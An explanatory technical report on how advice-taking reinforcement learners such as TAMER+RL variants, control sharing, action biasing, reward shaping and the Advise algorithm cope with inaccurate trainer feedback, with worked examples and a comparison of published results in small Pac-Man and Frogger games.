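# How advice-taking reinforcement learners fare as human feedback becomes less accurate

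## What is an advice-taking learner, and what counts as wrong advice?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. It may need thousands of attempts, because rewards are rare in many tasks. An advice-taking learner also learns from a trainer, which is a person, another program or a sensor that judges the learner's actions or suggests the next one. Good advice can greatly reduce the number of attempts. But trainers make mistakes, and these harm learning more with some methods of using advice than with others.

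An advice-taking learner already has a reward from its task, and through that reward it can eventually discover that the trainer was wrong. This differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune language models. As Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, RLHF serves tasks that have no reward function, so the program must estimate one from people's judgements, usually comparisons between two outputs. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) point out in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* that a learner with an imperfect teacher cannot tell which behaviour is desired unless it has a correct reward or some other extra information.

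### Learning a small grid game

*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) uses a simple game in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 by 5 squares. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and stepping into a fire loses 100, and either event ends the game. Every other move loses one point, and the game stops after 15 moves. Each square is a state, each move is an action, and one play of the game is an episode. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run, which here means taking the shortest safe route to the goal.

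The agent does not know the route. It keeps a table of Q-values, one for each pair of state and action, and each Q-value estimates the long-run reward of taking that action in that state. After every move, the standard algorithm, Q-learning, corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward just received and s′ the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (0.1 in this game) sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ (0.98) sets how much future rewards count.

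Suppose all entries start at zero and the agent happens to reach the goal from the square beside it. The entry for that move rises to 0.1 × 100 = 10. In a later episode, the agent enters the same neighbouring square from a direction it has not tried before. That move earns −1 but leads to a state whose best Q-value is now 10, so its entry becomes 0.1 × (−1 + 0.98 × 10) = 0.88. The goal's reward thus spreads backwards one square at a time, and the first estimates are well below the correct values of 100 and 97.

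The agent must also explore, since an action that looks poor may only be untried. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), a survey of the field, explains a common rule called ε-greedy selection, which takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. Much of this exploration is wasted, and a trainer can help reduce the waste. A reward given only at the goal is easy to write but sparse. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe correct feedback as a dense version of such a reward, because it gives the agent information at every step.

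### Evaluative feedback and action advice

Advice comes in two main forms. Evaluative feedback labels the action an agent has just taken "right" or "wrong", while action advice suggests which action to take next. If the agent is to the left of the goal and moves up, a trainer giving evaluative feedback responds "wrong", which rules out one of the four moves. A trainer giving action advice would have said "move right" before the agent moved. Najar and Chetouani call a single suggested action a contextual instruction, while *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term informative advice.

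The comparisons mostly involve four procedures for using advice, whatever form it takes. Reward shaping turns the advice into a number and adds it to the task's reward. Action biasing adds that number to the Q-values only when the learner chooses an action. Control sharing lets the trainer choose some of the actions, and policy shaping treats each piece of advice as evidence about which action is optimal.

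Some papers use two of these names for the advice itself. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) uses "reward shaping" when a trainer judges actions as good or bad, and "policy shaping" when the trainer replaces the agent's action with a better one. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) also calls action advice "policy shaping". Its learner carries out the suggested action, so the method is similar to control sharing. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether "policy shaping" tolerates certain errors without contradicting each other, because they use the name for different things. In this report, both names always refer to ways of using advice.

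### Accuracy, likelihood and chance

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, use two numbers to describe a trainer. The accuracy C, which they call consistency, is the probability that a piece of advice agrees with the optimal policy. The feedback likelihood L is the probability that the trainer responds to a given action. With L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, a hundred actions yield about fifty labels, of which about forty are correct and ten are wrong. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, call these two quantities accuracy and availability. Other authors give the noise level instead. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports coping with 40% noise, which for right/wrong labels is an accuracy of 0.6.

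The value of feedback with accuracy C depends on how C compares with the accuracy of a guess. A trainer labels an optimal action "right" with probability C, and mistakenly labels a non-optimal action "right" with probability 1 − C. By Bayes' rule, a "right" label therefore multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C). This factor is 4 at C = 0.8, about 1.2 at C = 0.55, and exactly 1 at C = 0.5, where the label changes nothing. Below 0.5, the labels are informative again, but in reverse. A trainer who is right 20% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the learner knows to invert the labels.

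Action advice has a different zero point. Suppose all n actions are equally likely to be optimal beforehand, and a mistaken trainer picks evenly among the n − 1 wrong ones. The trainer then suggests a given action with probability C if that action is optimal, and with probability (1 − C)/(n − 1) if a particular other action is. These probabilities are equal when C = 1/n, so advice at that accuracy carries no information. The grid game has four moves, so chance is 0.25, and advice from a trainer who is right only half the time still triples the odds of the suggested move against any single alternative.

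Whether a given accuracy is better than chance depends on the number of actions in the task. Nguyen and colleagues tested a "pessimistic" adviser on two tasks, setting its accuracy at 47.4% by halving that of their "realistic" adviser. This is slightly worse than chance for balancing a pole on a cart, which has two actions, but well above the chance level of one third for steering a robot, which has three.

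The way an experimenter generates mistakes also affects how much of the advice is wrong. *Ask-AC* (2022) simulates adviser error by returning a random action some of the time, but a random action is sometimes correct. With four actions to choose from, an adviser that answers randomly 60% of the time and correctly the rest of the time has a true accuracy of 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55.

### Three kinds of error

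Most controlled experiments use a program as the trainer, because people are slow and expensive, and they change as they grow familiar with the task. Bignold and colleagues could run 36 simulated trainers a hundred times each, which would be impractical with volunteers. But Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), warn that results with simulated trainers can differ from results with people. Much of the difference may come from how the errors are distributed, which C does not measure.

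The simplest way to model wrong advice is to flip each label independently. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer but that noise in the channel corrupts it with a fixed probability, 1 − C, regardless of the state or what came before. These errors average out. At C = 0.8, a single label is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of five labels on the same action about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than once in 2,000 cases. Lower accuracy only slows the averaging. At C = 0.55, the majority of 25 labels is still wrong about 30% of the time, and matching the reliability of 25 labels at C = 0.8 takes roughly a thousand labels. Griffith and colleagues argue that, in the limit, any feedback likelihood L above zero and any C other than 0.5 provide enough information to identify the optimal policy.

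Some errors are instead fixed to particular states. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe a person who does not understand a robot arm's joint limits and keeps approving movements the arm cannot safely make, but judges everything else correctly. Their own robot learned from a camera system with a similar problem. The system gave positive feedback whenever the gripper moved closer to a cup, but the gripper hid the cup completely in 25% of states and partly in another 12.5%, and there the system could give negative feedback to good moves. In simulations, they randomly chose which states would receive correct feedback, varying the share from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. A trainer who is right in 80% of states has the same average accuracy as one who flips a fifth of all labels, but in the other 20% of states, 25 labels for the same action repeat one mistake. A learner that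 treats those labels as independent evidence at C = 0.8 would put the odds at about 10¹⁵ to one in favour of the wrong conclusion.

People's mistakes seem to cluster in this way. When Scherf and colleagues had 28 participants advise a robot that sorted objects by weight, the wrong advice was concentrated on the choice of box, while advice on the general routine of reaching and grasping was mostly sound. Rules that a designer writes in advance can have the same defect. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), telling the agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder seemed harmless but made learning markedly worse, even in a simple environment without threats.

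In the grid game, wrong advice in a single state was enough to slow learning. Scherf and colleagues gave correct advice in every other state. In that one state, the trainer either chose at random among the three bad moves or always recommended "up". Their method distrusts advice that contradicts itself or that has led to low total reward. It converged significantly faster than an agent without advice when the mistakes varied, but significantly more slowly than that agent when the mistake was constant. The varying mistakes do not average out, since they never include the correct move, but their inconsistency lets the method detect that the trainer is unreliable.

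Worst-action advice is even more harmful. Bignold and colleagues list confusion, poor knowledge, noise and intentional malice as causes of inaccuracy, and a malicious trainer would recommend the lowest-value action in each state. Beside the fire, a randomly chosen wrong move usually wastes a step or two, but the worst move loses 100 points and ends the episode. Two trainers can therefore make the same number of mistakes, and so have the same C, but do very different amounts of damage. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues come close to this case with their 0% setting, in which the trainer approves of every poor action and disapproves of every good one, though even that trainer does not single out the worst action. Repeating the advice does not help here either, because it never varies.

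### Two harms and the break-even point

Wrong advice can slow learning or leave the agent with a worse policy when training ends. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, similarly distinguish how fast an agent learns a behaviour from its asymptotic performance, the level it finally reaches.

The usual measure of learning speed is cumulative reward, the sum over all training episodes or, equivalently, the area under the learning curve. Griffith and colleagues add up the reward from 300 episodes and express it relative to a no-advice baseline, the same algorithm running on the task's reward alone, so a negative number means the advice did harm. This sum doesn't distinguish slower learning from a worse final policy. An agent that earns nothing for 100 episodes and 90 points in each of the next 200 has the same total, 18,000, as one that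 earns 60 points in every episode, but it ends with a much better policy. Telling the two harms apart requires looking at the reward at the end of training, and training must last long enough for a slow learner to catch up. Which harm occurs depends partly on where the advice enters the algorithm. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested only methods that leave rewards and Q-values unchanged, since changing these can change the final policy.

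A method degrades gracefully if its advantage over the no-advice baseline shrinks gradually as C falls, reaching about zero when the advice becomes uninformative. Otherwise, the method will fall below the baseline at some level of accuracy, called its break-even accuracy. This level depends on the method, the task and the performance measure. For example, if the effect of bad advice wears off, a method can have a break-even accuracy for cumulative reward but none for final reward.

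Break-even accuracy can be far above chance. Cruz and colleagues trained 100 simulated robots to clean a table using seven actions, so chance accuracy was about 14%. With advice on a quarter of the steps, 75% accuracy brought no significant gain over learning alone, and 80% gave similar behaviour. At 95%, the robots did about as well as with perfect advice. They attribute the harm to wrong suggestions that led to failed states, where the robot lost a full point and the episode restarted. Such a steep improvement is plausible because, at the same advice rate, a robot that always obeys would follow at least one wrong suggestion in about 72% of 20-step episodes at 75% accuracy, but in only 22% at 95% accuracy.

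Other designs break even at much lower accuracy. The learner in *Ask-AC*, which decides when to consult the adviser and asks less often if asking does not help, matched or beat its baseline whenever accuracy exceeded 40%. The effect of more frequent advice depends on whether the trainer's accuracy is above or below the break-even point. In the cleaning task, more frequent advice at 75% accuracy tended to lower the reward slightly.

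## How does each method turn advice into action?

Najar and Chetouani describe a learner that uses Q-values as working in stages. It computes values from rewards, derives a policy from the values, and uses the policy to decide. Reward shaping adds advice to the rewards, so a mistake can affect every later stage. Action biasing, control sharing and policy shaping add it shortly before the decision. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the same distinction. It uses the term "reward shaping" only for methods that add something to the task's reward, and warns that the mathematical guarantees for these methods do not carry over directly to methods that act on the policy.

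### Origins in TAMER+RL and Advise

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches an agent and presses one button for good behaviour and another for bad. The program uses these signals to fit a function H(s, a) that predicts how the person would judge any action in any state. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction and ignores the task's reward.

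Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, joined such a model to an ordinary reinforcement learner and called the result TAMER+RL. They described human feedback as "informationally rich yet flawed" and the task's reward as "poor yet flawless", so they required the influence of H to fade so that the reward would ultimately determine behavior. They tried eight ways to combine the two, some of which are now little used, such as copying H into the initial Q-values or adding an extra action that meant "do what the trainer prefers". Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, kept the four that had worked best and named them reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. Action biasing selects actions in the same way as an earlier algorithm called Heuristically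 Accelerated Q-Learning, and control sharing is equivalent to an earlier method for reusing an old policy in a new task.

Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping and its algorithm, Advise, a year later. They objected that the older methods convert a label into points, although "right" and "wrong" refer to which action is optimal. To compare the methods, they simplified the older ones by storing feedback in a table instead of fitting a model. A wrong label changes only one entry in a table, whereas a fitted model generalises, so the error also changes its predictions for similar states.

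Najar and Chetouani use the name "policy shaping" more widely, so that it includes action biasing and control sharing.

### Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing

In the table version, a "right" label becomes +r_h and a "wrong" label becomes −r_h, where r_h is a number of points the designer chooses. H(s, a) stores the resulting value for each action in each state, and the influence weight B sets how much that value counts.

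Reward shaping replaces the task's reward R with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B · H(s, a)

and then runs the learning algorithm as usual. The algorithm treats the points for a label exactly like points from the task. It therefore passes them back to earlier states, just as it passes back the reward for reaching the goal.

Treating feedback as a reward fits poorly with what trainers mean by it. Knox and Stone argue that a person who approves of a move has already considered its long-term effects, so the approval is closer to a Q-value than to a reward. Adding up these judgements along a route counts the future more than once. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that trainers would also have to keep careful track of their earlier feedback to make it work as a reward. If an agent gets into trouble and then makes several good moves to limit the damage,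 the trainer would have to punish the original mistake by more than the total praise for those moves. Otherwise, the agent would gain reward overall by getting into trouble.

Action biasing adds the same points later. The learner takes the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + B · H(s, a)

but updates its Q-values from the task's reward alone. The points work as a temporary handicap: they can make a good action lose the comparison, but its stored Q-value is still correct when the handicap ends.

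Control sharing uses one source to choose each action instead of adding the two together. With probability min(B, 1), the learner takes the action with the highest H(s, a), and otherwise it chooses as it would have without a trainer. In both cases it learns from the reward that follows. Only the order of the H-values matters, so multiplying r_h by ten does not change the learner's behavior.

Control sharing uses either the trainer's feedback or the learner's own experience at any one time, so it can miss a conclusion that needs both. Suppose a trainer has labelled "up" as wrong, and the learner knows from experience that "down" is bad, which leaves "left" as the best of three moves. When the trainer is in control, neither "down" nor "left" has a label, so the two are tied and the learner may well move down. Griffith and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of the method that would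 remain even if the weight always matched the probability that the trainer was right.

Najar and Chetouani describe related rules for action advice. When actions are continuous, such as the force applied by a motor, a robot can carry out a weighted average of its own action and the supervisor's. Under another rule, the learner follows either its own policy or a model of the trainer's instructions, depending on confidence, which is measured as the difference in probability between a policy's two most likely actions.

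Q augmentation is a hybrid of action biasing and reward shaping. It uses Q(s, a) + B · H(s, a) when choosing an action, and again when updating the Q-values. The correction that the learner makes after each step then contains an additional term,

B · [γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This has the same effect as an extra reward for moving from actions with low predicted approval to actions with high predicted approval. Knox and Stone note that Q augmentation is nearly equivalent to look-ahead advice, a relative of potential-based shaping. They kept its weight constant, but reduced the weights of the other three methods over time.

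### How the influence weight rises and falls

In the earliest TAMER+RL experiments, the person finished training the agent before reinforcement learning began, so the weight only had to decrease. Knox and Stone multiplied it by 0.98 after every episode, which halves it in about 34 episodes and leaves 13% of it after 100.

Their 2012 version let the trainer step in at any time, so the weight had to be able to rise again. The program keeps a number between 0 and 1, called a trace, for each feature of the situation, such as a region of the track. While the trainer is giving feedback, the traces of active features rise by up to 0.2 per step. At other times, all traces shrink by a constant factor. The weight in a given state is an average of the traces that apply there, multiplied by a scaling constant. For control sharing on one task, this constant was 2, so the program always chose the trainer's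 preferred action once the average trace reached one half.

Griffith and colleagues use a simpler rule with a separate weight for each action in each state. A label raises that action's weight by b = 1, and the weight decays by d = 0.001 at each time step without a label. If the decay is a subtraction, the weight from a single label takes 900 steps to fall from 1 to 0.1. If each step instead removes 0.1% of the current weight, the same fall takes about 2,300 steps. Ten labels in quick succession raise the weight to almost 10. With subtraction, control sharing would then follow the trainer's advice in that state for nearly 9,000 steps before the learner's own policy could choose an action there.

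These rules depend on how much feedback has arrived and how recently, not on whether it was correct. Two contradictory labels for the same action raise the weight to 2, just as two matching labels do, even though at least one of the contradictory labels is probably wrong. A trainer at C = 0.55 who comments on everything therefore gains more influence than one at C = 0.95 who comments occasionally.

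Knox and Stone mention one exception, a system by Sridharan that raises the weight when the learner's policy agrees with the trainer's. Agreement is some evidence that the trainer is accurate, but it is weak evidence early in training, when the learner's policy is poor and would often disagree with a perfect trainer.

### How Advise counts labels

Advise has no separate influence weight. It calculates the strength of the advice from the labels and from an assumed accuracy C.

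Suppose an action has received u "right" labels and v "wrong" labels. If the action is optimal, each "right" label had probability C and each "wrong" label 1 − C, so the probability of this record is proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If it is not optimal, the exponents change places. Advise starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule. After cancellation, only the difference Δ = u − v remains:

P(action is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

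At C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two give 0.94. One "right" and one "wrong" label give 0.5, the same as no labels. Δ doesn't change when the human gives no feedback, so the formula needs no assumption about the feedback likelihood L.

This version judges each action separately and allows several to be optimal. Griffith and colleagues also derive a version for states with only one optimal action, and they use it in their experiments. The probability of action a is then proportional to

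C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over all other actions)

and dividing by the total over all actions makes the probabilities add up to one. Here, every label is informative about every action. If one action is wrong, the others become more likely, and a "right" label for one counts against the rest.

The two versions can give very different results. If C = 0.8 and one action has ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones while another has no labels, the general formula gives them probabilities of almost 1 and exactly 0.5, so it favours the labelled action by only two to one. Under the single-optimal-action formula, each "right" label multiplies the odds by four, so the ten extra labels favour that action by about a million to one. The stronger assumption gives correct advice more influence, but it also magnifies mistakes. If several actions are equally good and the trainer approves of only one,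 the formula counts that approval against the others. To keep the assumption true in their games, Griffith and colleagues subtracted ten points from the reward for any additional optimal action.

The formulas produce a feedback policy, π_F, which gives the probability of each action according to the labels. Advise multiplies it by the learner's own policy, π_R:

π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to one. Multiplication is the correct way to combine two independent pieces of evidence about which action is optimal. An action is likely only if it has support from both sources or very strong support from one.

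For this to work, π_R must reflect how sure the learner is. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. In each of many rounds, the program draws a random value from every action's distribution and records which action's value is highest. If "up" has the highest value in 900 of 1,000 rounds, its probability under π_R is 0.9. The distributions narrow as the learner gains experience, so the advice loses influence without a decay schedule.

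### One wrong pair of labels under each method

In an example state, the learner can choose between two actions, "up" and "down". It has correctly estimated their Q-values at 60 and 40, so up is better. The trainer mistakenly labels up "wrong" and down "right". Each label is worth 100 points, and both actions have the same influence weight, which starts at 1.

**Reward shaping.** The learner now receives 100 points too few for up and 100 too many for down. If its learning rate is 0.1 and neither action leads back to this state, one experience of each moves both Q-values to 50. A second experience of each moves them to 41 for up and 59 for down, so the learner now prefers the worse action. If the weight then dropped to zero, a learner that always took the action with the higher Q-value would have to move down another 28 times before the Q-value for down fell below 41 and it tried up again.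 Random exploration would correct the order sooner.

**Action biasing.** At a weight of 1, up scores 60 − 100 = −40 and down scores 40 + 100 = 140, so the learner moves down. The scores are equal when 60 − 100B = 40 + 100B, or B = 0.1. Once the weight falls below 0.1, the learner switches to up immediately, because the stored values are still 60 and 40. The switching point is the difference between the Q-values divided by twice the value of a label. It would be 0.01 if each label were worth 1,000 points, and if each were worth ten, the two actions would be tied at the starting weight of 1.

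**Control sharing.** The trainer prefers down, and the learner takes that action whenever the weight is 1 or more. At a weight of 0.5, it follows the trainer half the time and otherwise chooses up, the better action. As the weight falls, control sharing returns to up gradually, whereas action biasing switches all at once. At a weight of 0.3, action biasing still chooses down every time, while control sharing does so 30% of the time. At 0.05, action biasing always chooses up, but control sharing still chooses down 5% of the time. At a weight of 1, the Q-values have no effect on control sharing, so it would choose down even if up were worth 10,000 points. Action biasing would then choose up despite the trainer's labels.

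**Advise.** Suppose the label counts are Δ = −1 for up and Δ = +1 for down, the learner's own policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to up and 0.1 to down, and the assumed accuracy is 0.8. The single-optimal-action formula assigns a weight of 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2 = 0.25 to up and 0.8 × 0.2⁻¹ = 4 to down, a ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of down. Multiplying these weights by the policy's probabilities gives 0.225 for up and 0.4 for down, so the combined probability of up is 0.225/0.625 = 0.36. At an assumed accuracy of 0.55, the ratio is only about 1.5 to 1, and the combined probability of up is about 0.86. The general formula at 0.8 produces a combined probability of 0.69 for up, because each action's label then counts only for that action.

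More experience also weakens the mistake. If further play raises the learner's own probability for up from 0.9 to 0.99, the combined probability at an assumed accuracy of 0.8 rises from 0.36 to 0.86 with the same labels. More labels can correct the mistake too. If the trainer labels each action ten times in all, eight times correctly and twice wrongly, Δ becomes +6 for up and −6 for down, and the advice overwhelmingly favors up.

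The starting probability of 0.9 depends on how the learner converts the Q-values of 60 and 40 into probabilities. Cederborg and colleagues use ordinary Q-learning with Boltzmann selection, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/τ). A higher temperature τ makes the learner explore more. At their temperature of 1.5, a 20-point advantage would give odds of about 600,000 to 1 for up, and a pair of wrong labels that shifts the odds by a factor of 16 would have practically no effect. At a temperature of 9.1, the same advantage gives the 0.9 in the example. A low temperature therefore protects against wrong labels, but it also keeps correct labels from having much effect where the Q-values favor the wrong action by a wide margin.

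Boltzmann selection also helps to settle an objection to the claim that Advise avoids turning feedback into values. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published *Policy Shaping*, argued that counting labels into Δ is already such a conversion. The arithmetic supports the reviewer. With Boltzmann selection, multiplying by the single-optimal-action policy has exactly the same effect as adding

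τ · Δ · ln(C/(1 − C))

to each Q-value when choosing an action. In the example, a temperature of 9.1 and an assumed accuracy of 0.8 make each label worth about 12.6 points, and an assumed accuracy of 0.55 makes it worth about 1.8. Advise can therefore act as a form of action biasing. The practical difference is in how the size of the bonus is set. It comes from the assumed accuracy, shrinks to zero at 0.5 and changes sign below that, whereas the designer of an action-biasing learner picks 100 points by trial and error.

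### What the designer must set in advance

| Method | Settings for the advice | What a wrong label changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points per label (r_h), rise (b) and decay (d) of the weight | The reward, and through it the stored Q-values |
| Q augmentation | A model of the trainer's feedback and a constant weight | The choice of action and the Q-value update |
| Action biasing | Points per label, rise and decay of the weight | The choice of action |
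| Control sharing | Rise and decay of the weight | The choice of action |
| Advise | Assumed accuracy | The probability of each action |

The older methods' settings have no natural correct values. The right number of points depends on the size of the task's rewards and on the trainer's accuracy, and the right decay depends on how long the learner needs to find a good policy by itself. Griffith and colleagues tuned these numbers by hand under perfect feedback and kept them for the tests with worse feedback. They could have supplied the true accuracy to the older methods as well, but a designer who knows that C is 0.8 still doesn't know whether a label should be worth 10 points or 1,000.

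The assumed accuracy in Advise describes a measurable property of the trainer and stays the same when the task grows, but the designer still has to obtain a value for it. Cederborg and colleagues set it to 0.7 for their human trainers, while *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates it for each trainer during learning. The count of one setting against three also leaves out the learner's own policy, which has to express uncertainty sensibly. Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too early, so Griffith and colleagues added an exploration setting and tuned it by hand, to 0.5 in one game and 0.0001 in the other. All the methods in their comparison used the same base learner, but Advise depends most directly on that learner's probabilities.

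A wrong label that changes only the choice of action can still affect the Q-values indirectly, because the learner gains experience of different actions. The effect is larger with SARSA, the algorithm used in the TAMER+RL experiments. Q-learning updates the value of the previous move using the best available next action, while SARSA uses the action the learner actually takes next. If a move costs one point and leads to the state in the example, and the discount factor is 0.98, Q-learning adjusts the move's value towards −1 + 0.98 × 60 = 57.8, whether or not the trainer misleads the agent afterwards. If wrong advice makes the agent choose down, SARSA adjusts the value towards −1 + 0.98 × 40 = 38.2. This figure is accurate while the agent keeps obeying the trainer, and SARSA revises it upwards once the weight has decayed and the agent chooses up again.

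## Which methods did worse than no advice when compared side by side?

Control sharing did worse than no advice in three of the eight tests that Griffith and colleagues ran on all four methods. Action biasing and reward shaping each did worse in one, and Advise at worst matched the no-advice baseline. But the tests favoured Advise because it received the trainer's true accuracy, while the other methods kept settings that suited a perfect trainer.

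The poor result for control sharing conflicts with an earlier ranking by Knox and Stone. They had compared their four methods on two tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing beat both an ordinary reinforcement learner and an agent that followed only the trainer, in total reward and in reward at the end of training. Reward shaping, even at its best weight, made no significant difference to pole balancing. Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it alters the Q-value updates. But their feedback came from two trainers on one task and from one of the researchers on the other, and they did not vary its accuracy.

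### Two small games and a simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues used a version of Pac-Man with a 5 by 5 grid, two food pellets and one ghost. The agent can move in four directions. It earns 10 points for each pellet and another 500 for eating both, which wins the game. It loses one point per time step and 500 if the ghost catches it. In their version of Frogger, a frog must cross a 4 by 4 grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. It can move in four directions or stay where it is. It earns 500 points for crossing, and loses 500 for hitting a car or water hazard and one per time step.

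A person labelled the optimal action in every state. A program then simulated the trainer, withholding or reversing some of the labels according to the feedback likelihood L and the accuracy C. The baseline was Bayesian Q-learning without advice. Each run lasted 300 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 runs.

The program imitated four trainers. One commented on every action and was always right (L = 1.0, C = 1.0). Another was always right but commented on only a tenth of the actions (L = 0.1, C = 1.0). A "moderate" trainer commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time (L = 0.5, C = 0.8). The last commented on every action but was right only 55% of the time (L = 1.0, C = 0.55).

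Griffith and colleagues tried labels worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points with the perfect trainer, then used the best value with the other three trainers. That value was 100 points for action biasing in both games and for reward shaping in Pac-Man. For reward shaping in Frogger, they had to use one point because larger values could trap the agent in endless loops.

The paper describes each score as a percentage of the maximum possible cumulative reward "with respect to" the baseline. This most likely means that the baseline counts as 0 and the maximum as 1, so an agent with a score of 0.77 closed 77% of the gap between the baseline and the maximum. It is less plausible that the scores are shares of the maximum itself, because the lowest score, −2.87 in Pac-Man, would then put the agent about 1,460 points per episode below the baseline. That is more than the difference between winning and losing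 every game, so the agent would also have had to wander for hundreds of steps.

The headings of the published table contain a mistake, which Griffith and colleagues repeat in a shorter version of the paper. "Reduced consistency" stands above the values L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, and "reduced frequency" above L = 1.0 and C = 0.55. The names are right and the values have changed places. The text cites the column with −2.87 as the most extreme example of reduced consistency, and the graphs pair that name with C = 0.55. The scores also make more sense this way, since Advise could hardly gain 0.21 from labels that are barely better than chance. With the values in their proper places, the results are:

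| Trainer | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1.0, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |
| L = 1.0, C = 1.0 | Frogger | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.04 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.21 ± 0.05 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1.0 | Frogger | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |
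| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| L = 1.0, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.33 ± 0.17 | −2.87 ± 0.12 | −0.47 ± 0.30 | −0.01 ± 0.11 |
| L = 1.0, C = 0.55 | Frogger | 0.05 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.13 | 0 ± 0.08 | 0.02 ± 0.07 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. If they describe the spread between the 500 runs, the standard errors of the averages are about 22 times smaller, so even small differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

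### Where each method fell below the baseline

At C = 0.55, all three older methods did harm in Pac-Man, but only control sharing did harm in Frogger. The Pac-Man losses look much larger partly because the score divides the change in points by the gap between the no-advice baseline and the maximum. If the baseline averages 400 points out of a possible 510, the gap is only 110 points, and a score of −2.87 means a loss of about 316 points per episode. The same loss would give a score closer to zero in a game where the baseline fell further short of the maximum. The scores can rank methods within a game, but comparing −2.87 with −0.32 gives little indication of which game had the larger loss.

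Control sharing also scored below the baseline in Pac-Man at C = 0.8, so its break-even accuracy there was above 0.8. The break-even accuracy for action biasing and reward shaping was between 0.55 and 0.8. These ranges are rough because Griffith and colleagues tested no accuracy between 0.55 and 0.8, and the trainer at 0.55 also gave feedback twice as often as the trainer at 0.8.

They think control sharing failed because its influence weight was too high for the amount of information in the feedback. The weight rises with every comment and fades slowly, so a trainer who comments on every action keeps control of the agent's actions in the states it visits often, however poor the comments are.

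If the program stores only the latest label for each of four actions, one of which is optimal, the agent repeats an action labelled "right" until the trainer calls it "wrong", then picks among the others. At C = 0.55, it repeats the optimal action for an average of 1/0.45 = 2.2 turns and a bad one for 1/0.55 = 1.8 turns, so it chooses the optimal action about 29% of the time. An agent that moves at random would choose it 25% of the time. At C = 0.8, the figure rises to only 57%. A good policy already learned from the agent's own rewards would do better, but control sharing does not let the agent use it.

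With reward shaping, the trainer had little influence in Frogger, because each label was worth only one point in a game that awards 500 for a crossing. Even perfect advice brought a gain of only 0.11, so the score of exactly 0 at C = 0.55 is weak evidence that the method is harmless. In Pac-Man, where a label was worth 100 points, the same method lost 0.47.

Advise did not always score highest. With the moderate trainer in Pac-Man, it scored 0.13, against 0.25 for action biasing and 0.17 for reward shaping. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gave the advice too much influence, but that feedback was frequent enough for this to push the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops. With the same trainer in Frogger, Advise scored 0.22 and action biasing 0.09.

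### How many points a label should be worth

Griffith and colleagues then tested whether a different label value would have protected action biasing. They tried labels worth 0, 500 and 1,000 points with both the moderate trainer and the one at C = 0.55. They left out control sharing because it ignores the label's value, and reward shaping because of its loops.

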